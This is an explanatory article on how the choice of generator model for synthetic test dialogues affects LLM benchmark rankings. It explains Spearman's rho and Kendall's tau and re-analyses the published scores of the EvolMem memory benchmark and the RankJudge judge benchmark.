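# Do model rankings hold when a different model writes the test dialogues?

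## How generated test dialogues produce a ranking, and how two rankings are compared

A language model benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run several models on the tasks and rank them by score. People used to write most of the tasks, but in many recent benchmarks another language model makes up a user, a problem for that user, and the conversation in which the problem comes up. The model that writes the material is the *generator*, and the models that take the test are the *evaluated models*. Researchers could nearly always have picked a different generator. If a different choice would have changed the order of the evaluated models, the published ranking depends partly on the generator.

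### Why a language model writes the test

Teams usually generate test dialogues with a model to save money. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) built *AMemGym*, a benchmark for assistants that have to remember a user's circumstances over many conversations. They note that curating such conversations by hand is expensive and does not scale. Having people talk to the models costs even more, because a team would have to recruit testers again for every evaluation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) adds that this makes comparisons hard to repeat.

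Test sets published on the web can also end up in the training data of later models, which have then seen the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes single-use test cases from a generator as a remedy. Tests become outdated, too. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025), in *MEDAL*, a framework for testing chatbots in six languages, complain that most existing dialogue sets pair replies from obsolete chatbots with conversations between two humans. A generator can also supply test items in subjects where experts have written few, as *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) points out.

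Human spot checks of the generated material usually have good results. When Mendonça and colleagues had annotators rate how human the simulated users sounded in 600 dialogues, 98% of the dialogues scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Such checks are useful, but they don't validate the ranking, because two generators can both write natural, valid dialogues and still favor different models.

### From a topic to a ranking

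One case will do to show the steps. Shen, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *EvolMem*, test whether models remember what a user told them several sessions earlier. They start from 50 seed topics (computer programming, law, diet, email drafts and so on) and pair each topic with a kind of memory that the dialogue should test. A planner, here the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, turns each pair into outlines. An outline has at least five sessions, with a short summary and a number of turns for each, plus drafts of the final question, a reference answer and a checklist for marking. The generator takes an outline and writes the conversation out in full, completing the question, answer and checklist as it goes. (Part of the benchmark reworks existing long texts instead.)

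Three generators shared the writing of this benchmark's dialogues, while one model did all the planning. If only the writer changes, the two sets of dialogues being compared still share a planner. In other benchmarks, the replacement generator also picks the topics or creates the questions from scratch, so the ranking can change for more reasons and it is harder to tell which step caused the change.

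To make the test harder, Shen and colleagues have DeepSeek-V3.2 answer every question, and they discard each dialogue on which it scores 0.8 or more out of 1. The remaining dialogues are therefore the ones this *filter model* handles worst. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also one of the evaluated models, so it is tested without the dialogues it handled best. It also serves as a generator and as the planner. Mendonça and colleagues instead use GPT-4.1 to remove dialogues in which the simulated user switched to the wrong language or started acting as the chatbot. This removed 6.44% of 38,400 dialogues. This kind of filter is less likely to bias the ranking, because it leaves bad chatbot answers in.

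The evaluated models, seven of them in the memory benchmark, then read each surviving dialogue and answer its final question. For open-ended answers a *judge*, again a language model, gives a mark on each criterion in the checklist. The score for the answer is the weighted sum

S = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … ,

where J is the judge's mark on a criterion and w is the weight of that criterion. Questions with one right answer need no such judgment, and there a direct comparison with the reference suffices. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, a benchmark on how models cope when a user's requirements change in mid-conversation, leave the judge less room: a language model only picks out the relevant evidence from the final reply, and ordinary program code applies the pass-or-fail rules.

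These scores have to be combined into one number per model, and the method of combining them can change the ranking. Shen and colleagues measure seven abilities. They average five into a score for declarative memory (facts and events) and two into a score for non-declarative memory (habits and learned rules), and then average those two scores. This puts MiniMax-M2 third with 52.39 and Mistral-Large fourth with 52.35. A plain average over the seven abilities gives MiniMax-M2 60.37 and Mistral-Large 60.53, so the two models change places even though the dialogues and answers are the same. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judges, instead uses a Bradley–Terry rating, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses.

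Sorting the models by aggregate score gives the ranking. A fair test of the generator has to keep the evaluated models, the judge and the aggregation the same, and change only the model that writes the dialogues. The filter is harder to hold constant, because even with the same filter model and threshold, it may remove many more dialogues from one generator than from another.

### Fixed dialogues and live conversations

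The dialogues described so far are written before any evaluated model sees them, and every model reads the same text. This is the older approach. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), automatic evaluation before large language models gave a system a human-written conversation history and scored a single reply.

The alternative is a *user simulator*, a generator that plays the user and responds to the evaluated model during the conversation. Mendonça and colleagues used two, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27b. Each simulator used a scene and a persona to write an opening message, which went to all eight chatbots. The conversations diverged after the first reply. Chen and colleagues' simulator is more constrained. A language model reads the evaluated model's last reply and records what the evaluated model did and what it missed. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting an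 error or supplying a missing fact, and a language model writes the user's message.

Chen's group objects to scripted users because a script fixes the history before the tested model has responded. This is a real weakness, since a model that asks good questions gets no credit for it. But in live conversation, no two models take the same test. Designers try to reduce these differences. In the live benchmark of *EvalMem* (2026), each session opens with the same message for every system. The simulated user has a list of facts to reveal, and near the last turn a special routine brings out any that remain. The questions afterwards are the same for all systems. Cheng and colleagues also fix the opening messages and the underlying facts, and they credit this grounding for the minimal effect on their results when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated user.

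Fixed dialogues are written before the evaluated model runs, but a live simulator interacts with the model at every turn, so it can treat one model differently from another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests this by making the simulated user give more favorable feedback to one selected agent. The agents' scores and ranks changed, and none of the four existing suites for checking simulators detected the cause.

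### Harder for everyone, or harder for some

Suppose a second generator writes harder dialogues and every evaluated model scores ten points lower. This is a difficulty shift, and it leaves the ranking unchanged. In an order shift, some models lose more points than others, and at least one pair changes places. Both kinds of shift make scores from different papers hard to compare. If one paper reports 70 for a model on dialogues from one generator, and another reports 65 for a different model on dialogues from another, the five-point difference may come from the models or the dialogues, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

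Image recognition research provides good evidence that difficulty can change a great deal while the ranking of models holds. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews work on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Models' accuracy drops sharply on newer photo collections, but their ranking stays stable. The paper concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute error rates. *LaoBench* (2025), a Lao-language benchmark, provides a small parallel with language models. It scores each model by how often it beats a baseline model, and changing the baseline shifted the win rates but left the ranking largely the same.

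The ImageNet result may not carry over to generated test dialogues, because a language model that writes the dialogues may well be one of the models being ranked, or closely related to one. ImageNet's photographs came from web search, and none of the ranked models helped make them.

Rankings also change more easily when scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeats its tests with three versions of the prompt. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the versions, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.242. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, but models in the middle changed places. Scores there are so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 can move a model several places without any meaningful difference in performance.

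### The rank-change table

A *rank-change table* lists each evaluated model's rank under each generator and how many places the model moved. Here is an invented example with five models and two generators, X and Y.

| Model | Score on X | Rank on X | Score on Y | Rank on Y | Rank change | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 70 | 2 | down 1 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 2 | 71 | 1 | up 1 | 1 |
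| C | 71 | 3 | 57 | 4 | down 1 | 1 |
| D | 64 | 4 | 59 | 3 | up 1 | 1 |
| E | 55 | 5 | 43 | 5 | none | 0 |

The mean score falls from 70 to 60, so generator Y's dialogues are ten points harder on average. If every model had lost exactly ten points, the scores on Y would have been 72, 68, 61, 54 and 45, in the old order. The actual scores differ from these by −2, +3, −4, +5 and −2. These differences are the *model-by-generator interaction*, the part of a score that depends on the specific pairing of model and generator. The ranking changes only because of them. A led B by four points on X, but B's difference is five points better than A's, so B scores one point higher on Y.

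In tables of this kind, a model can change rank without performing unusually, because when one model falls, every model it passes moves up a place. The size of the changes also depends on the reference ranking. Shen and colleagues measure each model's change from the overall ranking, which includes the dialogues of the generator being compared. That overlap should make the changes look smaller than they would in a direct comparison of two generators.

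### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

A rank correlation summarizes the table as one number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

Spearman's rho starts from the last column. Let D be the sum of the squared rank differences and n the number of models. Without ties,

rho = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)).

In the example, D = 4 and n = 5, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. A complete reversal of five models would give D = 40 and rho = −1.

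Kendall's tau ignores distances and looks at pairs. For each pair of models, either both generators put the same one ahead (an agreeing pair) or they disagree (a reversed pair). Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / (all pairs).

Five models make ten pairs. The two rankings have opposite orders for the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) and agree on the other eight, so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which is one pair in five here.

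The same two rankings thus give a rho of 0.80 and a tau of 0.60, so comparing a tau from one paper with a rho from another would be a mistake. *LaoBench* reports both for the agreement between two judges, a rho of 0.83 and a tau of 0.71. A separate calculation is needed to find how high either number must be to beat chance, or to match what sampling noise alone would produce.

Ties need some care. For rho, tied models share the average of the places they occupy, so two models tied for fourth and fifth both get 4.5. The short formula is then no longer exact, and the proper calculation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. For tau, a tied pair counts as neither agreeing nor reversed. The common version, tau-b, also adjusts the denominator:

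tau-b = (agreeing − reversed) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)),

where P is the number of all pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

Cheng and colleagues scored eight language models in live conversation and again on fixed transcripts of conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 both scored 0.244 live, but the published table ranks Gemini fourth and GPT-4.1 fifth, perhaps on further decimals. On the fixed transcripts, the table shows GPT-4.1 rising to third and Gemini staying fourth. The published ranks give a rho of 0.90 and a tau of 0.79. Treating the two models as tied in the live ranking gives a rho of 0.92 and a tau of 0.84.

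### One long fall against many short moves

Because rho squares the differences in rank, long moves lower it disproportionately. Suppose the first of five models falls to last and the others each move up one place. The first model contributes 16 to D and the others contribute 1 each, so D = 20 and rho = 0, the average value for two unrelated rankings, even though four of the five models kept their relative order. Tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.20.

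The contrast is clearer when both scenarios reverse the same number of pairs, which takes eight models. In one scenario, the top model falls to fifth and the four models it passes each rise by one. In the other, first swaps with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth. Each scenario reverses four of the 28 pairs, so tau is 0.71 in both. But D is 20 for the long fall and 8 for the swaps, so rho is 0.76 and 0.90, respectively. If a generator makes one model fall several places, rho therefore drops more than it would for neighbor swaps that reverse the same number of pairs, while tau drops equally in both cases.

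Neither measure depends on where in the ranking a change happens. A swap between first and second place lowers the coefficient as much as one between seventh and eighth, although readers choosing a model care mostly about the top. Both measures also ignore the size of the score gap, so a one-point lead that becomes a one-point deficit counts as much as a twenty-point reversal. The table of scores and rank changes should therefore accompany the coefficient.

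Two rankings can correlate fairly well and still disagree about which system is best. Cheng and colleagues tested ten memory systems, which store and retrieve what a user has said in different ways, all built on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Between live conversation and fixed transcripts, the published rank changes give D = 34 and nine reversed pairs out of 45, so rho is 0.79 and tau is 0.60. However, the system that came first in live conversation came fourth on the transcripts, so a developer who relied on the transcripts would have chosen a different one. The researchers think the rankings probably differ because a memory system's operations depend closely on the conversations it has itself conducted.

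It also matters which two rankings a coefficient compares. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranks 25 customer-service agents and reports a rho of 0.94 with one user simulator and 0.93 with another. Each rho compares a judge's ranking with a ranking by verified task success under the same simulator, so both could be this high even if switching simulators changed the order of the agents.

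## EvolMem: memory dialogues written by three different models

Shen and colleagues posted their *EvolMem* paper on January 7, 2026. The benchmark comes reasonably close to a fair test of the generator's effect, because three models wrote dialogues from one planner's outlines and the same seven models answered the questions. The writers were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning (xAI). The evaluated models were Gemini-3-Pro (Google), GPT-5.1 (OpenAI), MiniMax-M2, Mistral-Large, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) and Llama-4-Maverick (Meta). Only DeepSeek-V3.2 served as both a writer and an evaluated model.

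The benchmark has 1,600 dialogues, which average 6.82 sessions and 29.49 turns. It tests seven abilities, five of which count as declarative memory: retrieval (finding a fact in a lot of irrelevant talk), summarization (keeping track as goals change), isolation (remembering which source a piece of information came from), inference (reasoning from contradictory clues) and reproduction (restating the steps of a procedure). The two non-declarative abilities are learning (picking up a rule from repeated examples) and habituation (following an earlier instruction without a reminder).

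The models differ most on habituation. In one dialogue the user has come to expect the model to restyle every statement. Gemini-3-Pro does so, while DeepSeek-V3.2 just answers the latest question. Gemini-3-Pro scores 84.16 on this ability and the other six models score between 14.79 and 25.24, a gap that strongly affects the overall ranking.

Shen and colleagues also had three annotators check 50 random samples, and about 95% passed as valid. That is a decent result for the benchmark as a whole, but the check covered fewer than 20 samples per generator on average, too few to tell whether one generator wrote better questions than another.

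### The rank changes

To see how much the choice of writer affects the rankings, EvolMem grouped the dialogues by the model that wrote them, scored the seven models on each group, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The table gives the scores, with ranks and rank changes in parentheses.

| Model | Overall | DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues | GPT-4.1's dialogues | Grok's dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
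| Gemini-3-Pro | 67.47 (1) | 67.81 (1) | 61.93 (4, down 3) | 65.71 (3, down 2) |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.82 (2) | 67.29 (2) | 60.69 (5, down 3) | 65.41 (4, down 2) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.39 (3) | 65.55 (4, down 1) | 62.40 (2, up 1) | 67.15 (1, up 2) |
| Mistral-Large | 52.35 (4) | 66.81 (3, up 1) | 62.18 (3, up 1) | 65.71 to 67.15 (2, up 2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.18 (5) | 63.49 (5) | 57.76 (6, down 1) | 60.76 (6, down 1) |
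| Kimi-K2 | 49.50 (6) | 63.38 (6) | 62.79 (1, up 5) | 63.49 (5, up 1) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 37.53 (7) | 46.84 (7) | 42.30 (7) | 45.65 (7) |
| Sum of squared changes, D | | 2 | 46 | 18 |
| Spearman's rho with overall | | 0.964 | 0.179 | 0.679 |

The table gives a range for Mistral-Large's score on Grok's dialogues. The other six models rank first and third through seventh, so Mistral-Large must rank second, with a score between those of the first- and third-ranked models.

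With seven models, n(n² − 1) is 336, and the formula for rho shortens to

rho = 1 − D/56.

On DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues, MiniMax-M2 and Mistral-Large swap places and no other model moves, so D is 2. On GPT-4.1's dialogues, D is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 25 = 46, with Kimi-K2 contributing the 25, more than half the total. On Grok's dialogues, four models move two places and two move one place, so D is 18. The resulting coefficients match those in the paper's appendix, which lists them as 96.43%, 17.86% and 67.86%.

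The appendix compares each generator only with the overall ranking. The same scores also allow direct comparisons between generators, which better show what happens when one writer replaces another. The last two columns of the next table repeat each calculation without one of the models.

| Rankings compared | D | rho | Reversed pairs (of 21) | tau | rho without Kimi-K2 | rho without Llama-4-Maverick |
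|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and overall | 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 and overall | 46 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.54 | −0.31 |
| Grok and overall | 18 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 | 48 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok | 20 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 and Grok | 20 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

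The rankings from DeepSeek-V3.2's and GPT-4.1's dialogues are close to unrelated, with a rho of 0.14. Each has a rho of 0.64 with the ranking from Grok's dialogues. The GPT-4.1 and Grok rankings order four pairs of models differently, and Kimi-K2 is in all four. The DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok rankings order six pairs differently, and most of those involve smaller moves near the top.

### Two impossible coefficients

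The paper's main text reports Spearman correlations of 0.90 for DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues and 0.05 for GPT-4.1's, but the appendix reports 0.96 and 0.18.

Neither 0.90 nor 0.05 can be a Spearman correlation between two untied rankings of seven models. The rank differences add up to zero, so the sum of their squares must be even, and rho can only move in steps of 2/56, or about 0.036. The possible values nearest to 0.90 are 0.89 and 0.93, and those nearest to 0.05 are 0.04 and 0.07. No two published scores within a column are equal, so ties don't explain the figures.

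In the table above, Kendall's tau is 0.90 between DeepSeek-V3.2 and the overall ranking, and 0.05 between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1. The paper reports the same two numbers but labels them Spearman correlations and doesn't mention tau, so the match may be a coincidence. The appendix coefficients follow from the published scores, so they are the better ones to cite. The correction doesn't change the broad picture, since 0.18 is also a very low correlation.

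### Why Kimi-K2 rose from sixth to first

Kimi-K2 moved up five places, out of a possible six, even though its score fell slightly, from 63.38 on DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues to 62.79 on GPT-4.1's. It came first on GPT-4.1's dialogues because every other model's score fell more.

On average, the seven models scored 4.4 points lower on GPT-4.1's dialogues than on DeepSeek-V3.2's. This average drop is a shift in difficulty and can't change the models' order. Kimi-K2 lost only 0.6 points, so its model-by-generator interaction, the difference between its change and the average change, is about +3.9 points. GPT-5.1 has the next largest interaction, at −2.2 points.

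If Kimi-K2 had lost the average amount, it would have scored 58.9 and come fifth. The extra 3.9 points moved it past four models that were within 1.7 points of one another. Llama-4-Maverick trails the next model by 15 points, so it could have gained three times as much without moving up a place. Kimi-K2's jump in rank therefore reflects how close the top scores were more than how differently it responded to GPT-4.1's writing.

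The top five models on GPT-4.1's dialogues are within 2.1 points of each other, and the top four are within 0.9. The appendix measures changes in rank from the overall ranking, where second to fifth place span only 0.64 points, so those starting positions are also close to arbitrary.

A difference of 2.1 points could be noise. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores and doesn't report how many dialogues each generator wrote, so the following estimate is rough. If each generator wrote a third of the 1,600 dialogues, and a model's scores on single dialogues have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of its average is 40/√533, or about 1.7 points. If two models' scores on the same dialogues correlate at 0.5, the gap between their averages also has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Two standard errors would be about 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between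 first and fifth place.

Kimi-K2's position relative to Gemini-3-Pro changed more, from 4.4 points behind to 0.9 ahead. Under the same assumptions, that 5.3-point shift is a little over two standard errors. It would be mild evidence of a real effect if someone had picked the pair in advance. But Kimi-K2 stands out only because it moved the most of the seven models, and the largest of several noisy shifts will often look like a real effect.

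Research on ordinary benchmarks has found a similar pattern. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored hundreds of models on half of the items in each of five multiple-choice and reasoning benchmarks. They chose the items on which equally able models from different families (such as Llama and Qwen) differed least, and kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall rankings barely changed, with tau-b between 0.90 and 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other changed order. Even random halves with the same mix reversed 11% to 35% of these pairs.

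Those benchmarks have between 1,267 and 14,042 items, so half of one is usually larger than a third of *EvolMem*. Each half is also compared with the full benchmark that contains it, which makes reversals less likely. Two separate sets of a few hundred dialogues each should therefore produce at least as many reversals among models with nearly tied scores, even if the same generator wrote both sets.

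*MÖVE* computed confidence intervals for the score differences between models and could tell apart only 18% of adjacent pairs in the ranking on summarization and 5% on question answering. With public datasets alone, where the samples are larger, the shares rose to 26% and 24%.

The model at the top of a noisy table usually owes its place partly to luck, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias by resampling the tasks of 14 benchmarks, and its corrections to the winner's score ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points. Kimi-K2 leads by 0.39 points on GPT-4.1's dialogues, so a correction well within that range would erase its lead.

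Removing Kimi-K2 raises the correlation between the ranking on GPT-4.1's dialogues and the overall ranking from 0.18 to 0.54. The remaining six models then rank in the same order on GPT-4.1's and Grok's dialogues: MiniMax-M2, Mistral-Large, Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-4-Maverick.

The 0.54 figure isn't reliable, though. Removing Llama-4-Maverick instead gives −0.31, because this weak model is last in every column and accounts for much of the agreement that remains. With so few models, removing one can change whether two rankings look moderately similar or mildly opposed. How often chance alone would produce such coefficients is a separate question.

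### The overall ranking as a yardstick

The overall ranking includes each generator's dialogues, which raises the correlations in the appendix. Three unrelated sets of scores with equal spread and equal weight would each have an expected Pearson correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with their average, because each set makes up a third of it.

*EvolMem*'s appendix does not correct for the overlap between a part and the whole that contains it, as questionnaire designers usually do. For example, *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the French version*, a study of a quality-of-life questionnaire for people with Tourette syndrome, corrects for this overlap when correlating an item with the subscale it belongs to. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for judging the validity of benchmarks, takes a related precaution with model rankings by reporting separately how well a subset agrees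 with the full test and how well two subsets agree with each other.

The published scores allow a similar correction here, which compares the ranking from each generator's dialogues with the average score on the other two generators' dialogues. For DeepSeek-V3.2, rho drops from 0.96 to 0.50. For Grok, it rises slightly, from 0.68 to 0.75. For GPT-4.1, it rises from 0.18 to between 0.41 and 0.49, depending on Mistral-Large's exact score on Grok's dialogues.

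When each writer is compared with the other two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 are about equally unusual, and Grok is the most typical. The appendix, by contrast, makes DeepSeek-V3.2 look like a faithful generator and GPT-4.1 like a much less faithful one.

Part of the difference comes from how the scores are combined, so the overlap can't explain all of it. GPT-5.1 scores 52.82 overall but 67.29, 60.69 and 65.41 on the three sets of dialogues. No weighted average of those three scores can be lower than 60.69, so the overall column and the generator columns must use different ways of averaging.

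Habituation is one of only two non-declarative abilities, so it counts for a quarter of the overall score, while retrieval counts for a tenth. Gemini-3-Pro leads overall by 14.65 points because it is the only model that does well on habituation. It comes fourth on declarative memory. It leads by half a point on DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues and doesn't lead on the other two sets.

How the scores are averaged can change the ranking even when the generators stay the same. Ranking the models on declarative memory alone, with the same mix of generators, gives a rho of 0.75 with the overall ranking, not much higher than the 0.68 the appendix reports for Grok. The only change in the DeepSeek-V3.2 column is that MiniMax-M2 and Mistral-Large swap places. A plain average of the seven abilities produces the same swap, so it may have nothing to do with the generator.

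The direct comparisons between generators, which gave 0.14, 0.64 and 0.64, are the better evidence that the model rankings changed from one set of dialogues to another. They avoid the overlap, and presumably the mismatch in averaging too, since the three columns seem to be calculated the same way.

### What changed besides the writer

Shen and colleagues attribute the low correlation for GPT-4.1 to differences in the topics that survived the filter and in the models' style and "concentration". The difference in topics is at most an indirect effect of which model wrote the dialogues.

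The shared planner should have limited the differences between the sets. But the paper doesn't specify whether all three generators wrote from the same outlines or each received its own share. If the outlines were divided, the sets would have differed in their outlines as well as in which model wrote them.

The filter is a bigger problem, because it removed the dialogues that DeepSeek-V3.2 handled well. If DeepSeek-V3.2 does well on 70 of 100 dialogues from one writer and 40 of 100 from another, the filter leaves 30 from the first, all from the hard end of that writer's range, and 60 from the second, which are closer to that writer's usual difficulty. Even if the models ranked the same on both sets before the filter, they might not afterward.

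Older work shows how strongly this kind of filter can affect a ranking. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four English-language test sets separately with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text, dropped the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few easy examples remained. They then ranked all 18 models on what was left.

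The models' ranking depended on which model filtered the examples. When a model was tested on examples it had filtered itself, its rank never improved, and all but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, typically fell several places. Strong filters also narrowed the range of scores. On one test set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after the strongest filter none exceeded 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank a lot. Human annotators had also disagreed more often about the correct labels of the examples that remained.

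These models were much smaller and fine-tuned for each task, and *EvolMem* filters by the model's own answers in a single pass, so the numbers won't carry over. The mechanism still applies, though, and would put DeepSeek-V3.2, which comes fifth or sixth on every set, at a disadvantage.

The filter may handicap DeepSeek-V3.2 less than it seems to. The model averages 76.91 on isolation in the final test, although the filter should have left only dialogues on which it scored below 80. It probably did better at the second attempt on dialogues it had failed the first time, though nearly all of its scores could instead be just under the cutoff. If it did improve, luck played a considerable part in which dialogues stayed. *ARCH-B* (2026) screened 2,200 candidate benchmark questions with four models and kept those that at most half of the models answered correctly, so its screening doesn't handicap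 only one competitor.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote some of the dialogues, which could have given it an advantage on them that researchers call *generator self-preference*. Among the six models with exact scores in all three columns, DeepSeek-V3.2 is 1.1 points above average on its own dialogues, 0.2 below on GPT-4.1's and 0.6 below on Grok's. The direction fits self-preference, but the difference is well within the likely noise, and the filter may have masked a larger one. There is no sign that models do better on dialogues written by another model from the same company. GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, but it lost more points than any other model when moving from DeepSeek-V3.2's dialogues to GPT-4.1's.

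The paper reports a Jaccard similarity of 83.53% between the topics of DeepSeek-V3.2's and GPT-4.1's dialogues. This is the number of topics the two sets share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. (The researchers must have counted something finer than the fifty seed topics, or weighted the topics, because an unweighted count needs at least 85 topics to give this percentage.) With an overlap this high, missing topics alone are unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.14. But the ordinary Jaccard measure ignores how often each topic occurs, so two sets can have a similarity of 100% even if one is mostly about law and the other mostly about trip planning.

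A changed mix of topics can reorder models. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) computed a range of plausible ranks for each of 15 models from their answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, with each question asked in 100 prompt wordings. When they allowed for a different choice of wordings, the ranks were nearly fixed, but allowing for a different choice of subjects made the ranges overlap, and three models could each have been fourth. If that holds for memory dialogues, the subject matter left by the filter may affect rankings more than a generator's style does. Shen and colleagues don't separate the two effects, which would require comparing dialogues that different models wrote from the same outline.

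The mix of abilities may matter even more than the mix of topics. The researchers adapted the inference dialogues from an existing long-text test, in which a model has to track the values of variables, instead of having the three writers produce them. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the assistant's replies. The paper doesn't specify whether these dialogues count in the DeepSeek-V3.2 column, but they can't be GPT-4.1's or Grok's.

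Inference is Kimi-K2's weakest ability relative to the field (43.36, against an average of 62.48) and Gemini-3-Pro's best (92.05). Dialogues without inference should therefore help Kimi-K2 and hurt Gemini-3-Pro, as they do in the GPT-4.1 column. A crude check is to average the seven abilities with and without inference. Leaving it out moves Kimi-K2 ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, and MiniMax-M2 and Mistral-Large ahead of GPT-5.1. These changes appear in both the GPT-4.1 and Grok columns. Leaving out inference also raises the average's correlation with GPT-4.1's ranking from 0.14 to 0.54, and with Grok's from 0.64 to 0.89.

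A good part of the writer's apparent effect could therefore come from the kinds of question each set contains. This doesn't prove that the missing inference dialogues caused the reordering, because the ability scores pool all the writers, and Kimi-K2 would still be only fifth on the average score with inference excluded.

### The case for several generators

Shen and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders should use several generators, because a diverse dataset makes evaluations more accurate and fairer. This is sensible practical advice, since a different model ranked first on each generator's dialogues. Kimi-K2 ranked first on those written by GPT-4.1, MiniMax-M2 on those written by Grok, and Gemini-3-Pro on those written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

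The data don't fully support the claim about accuracy. Without an independent ranking of the models' memory, we can't tell whether the combined result is more accurate than any of the three, and a low correlation with the overall ranking doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 wrote poor dialogues. Combining the sets doesn't produce a clear winner either. With equal weight for each generator, four models score too close together to separate: Gemini-3-Pro averages 65.15, MiniMax-M2 65.03, GPT-5.1 64.46, and Mistral-Large between 64.90 and 65.38. Gemini-3-Pro's large overall lead comes from the weight on habituation.

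The scores do support a coarser ranking. Llama-4-Maverick is last on every set by at least 15 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 is always behind Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1, MiniMax-M2 and Mistral-Large, by about 2 to 6 points, although part of that gap may come from its use as the filter. The order of those four depends on the set of dialogues, and Kimi-K2 can rank above or below them.

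## RankJudge: conversation pairs rebuilt with a second generator

The three sets of dialogues in *EvolMem* differed in more than who wrote them. *RankJudge*, released in May 2026 by a team at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, came closer to isolating the effect of the writer. The team built the benchmark with one generator, rebuilt it the same way with another, and ran the same 21 models on both versions. The models act as judges, so their scores measure how well they spot what is wrong with a conversation, not how well they hold one.

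### One planted flaw per pair

The generator starts from a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report, and writes two conversations in which a user asks an assistant about the document. Every reply in one conversation should be sound, while exactly one reply in the other has one of seven flaws: contradicting an earlier turn, evading the question, burying the answer in disorganized text, making something up, forgetting an instruction, failing to ask what an ambiguous question means, or refusing to answer for no good reason. The generator plans each conversation turn by turn before writing it, so the correct verdict is known from the start.

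A judge has to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. With two conversations of three turns each and seven types of flaw, a random guess would be right one time in 42. In one pair, the user asks whether some indicator variables in a paper are learned. The assistant replies that it's unclear from the material whether the variables take part in backpropagation, although the paper states that they don't. The lowest-rated judge, gpt-oss-20b, picked the right conversation and the right turn but called the flaw an evasion instead of a needless refusal, so it got no credit.

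GPT-5.5 wrote the published pairs and also checked whether the plan made sense, whether the conversations followed it, and whether the source supported the assistant's claims. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The team then dropped 118 pairs on which all the judges gave the same verdict, 17 that the team had found mislabeled or ambiguous when checking by hand, and the 34 hardest, because bad labels were most common among the hardest pairs. This left 652 pairs.

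### From verdicts to a rating

The Bradley–Terry model treats each verdict as a match between a judge and a conversation pair. The judge wins if it gets all three answers right, and otherwise the pair wins. Every judge j and every pair q has a positive strength θ, and the model assumes that

P(j is right about q) = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q).

The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At that point, each judge's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts for it:

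wins of j = sum over all pairs q of θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q).

The right-hand side grows with θⱼ, so if all judges face the same pairs, a judge with more wins always has a higher strength, and the ranking matches a simple count of correct answers. The model is still useful because it also rates each pair's difficulty and handles missing verdicts.

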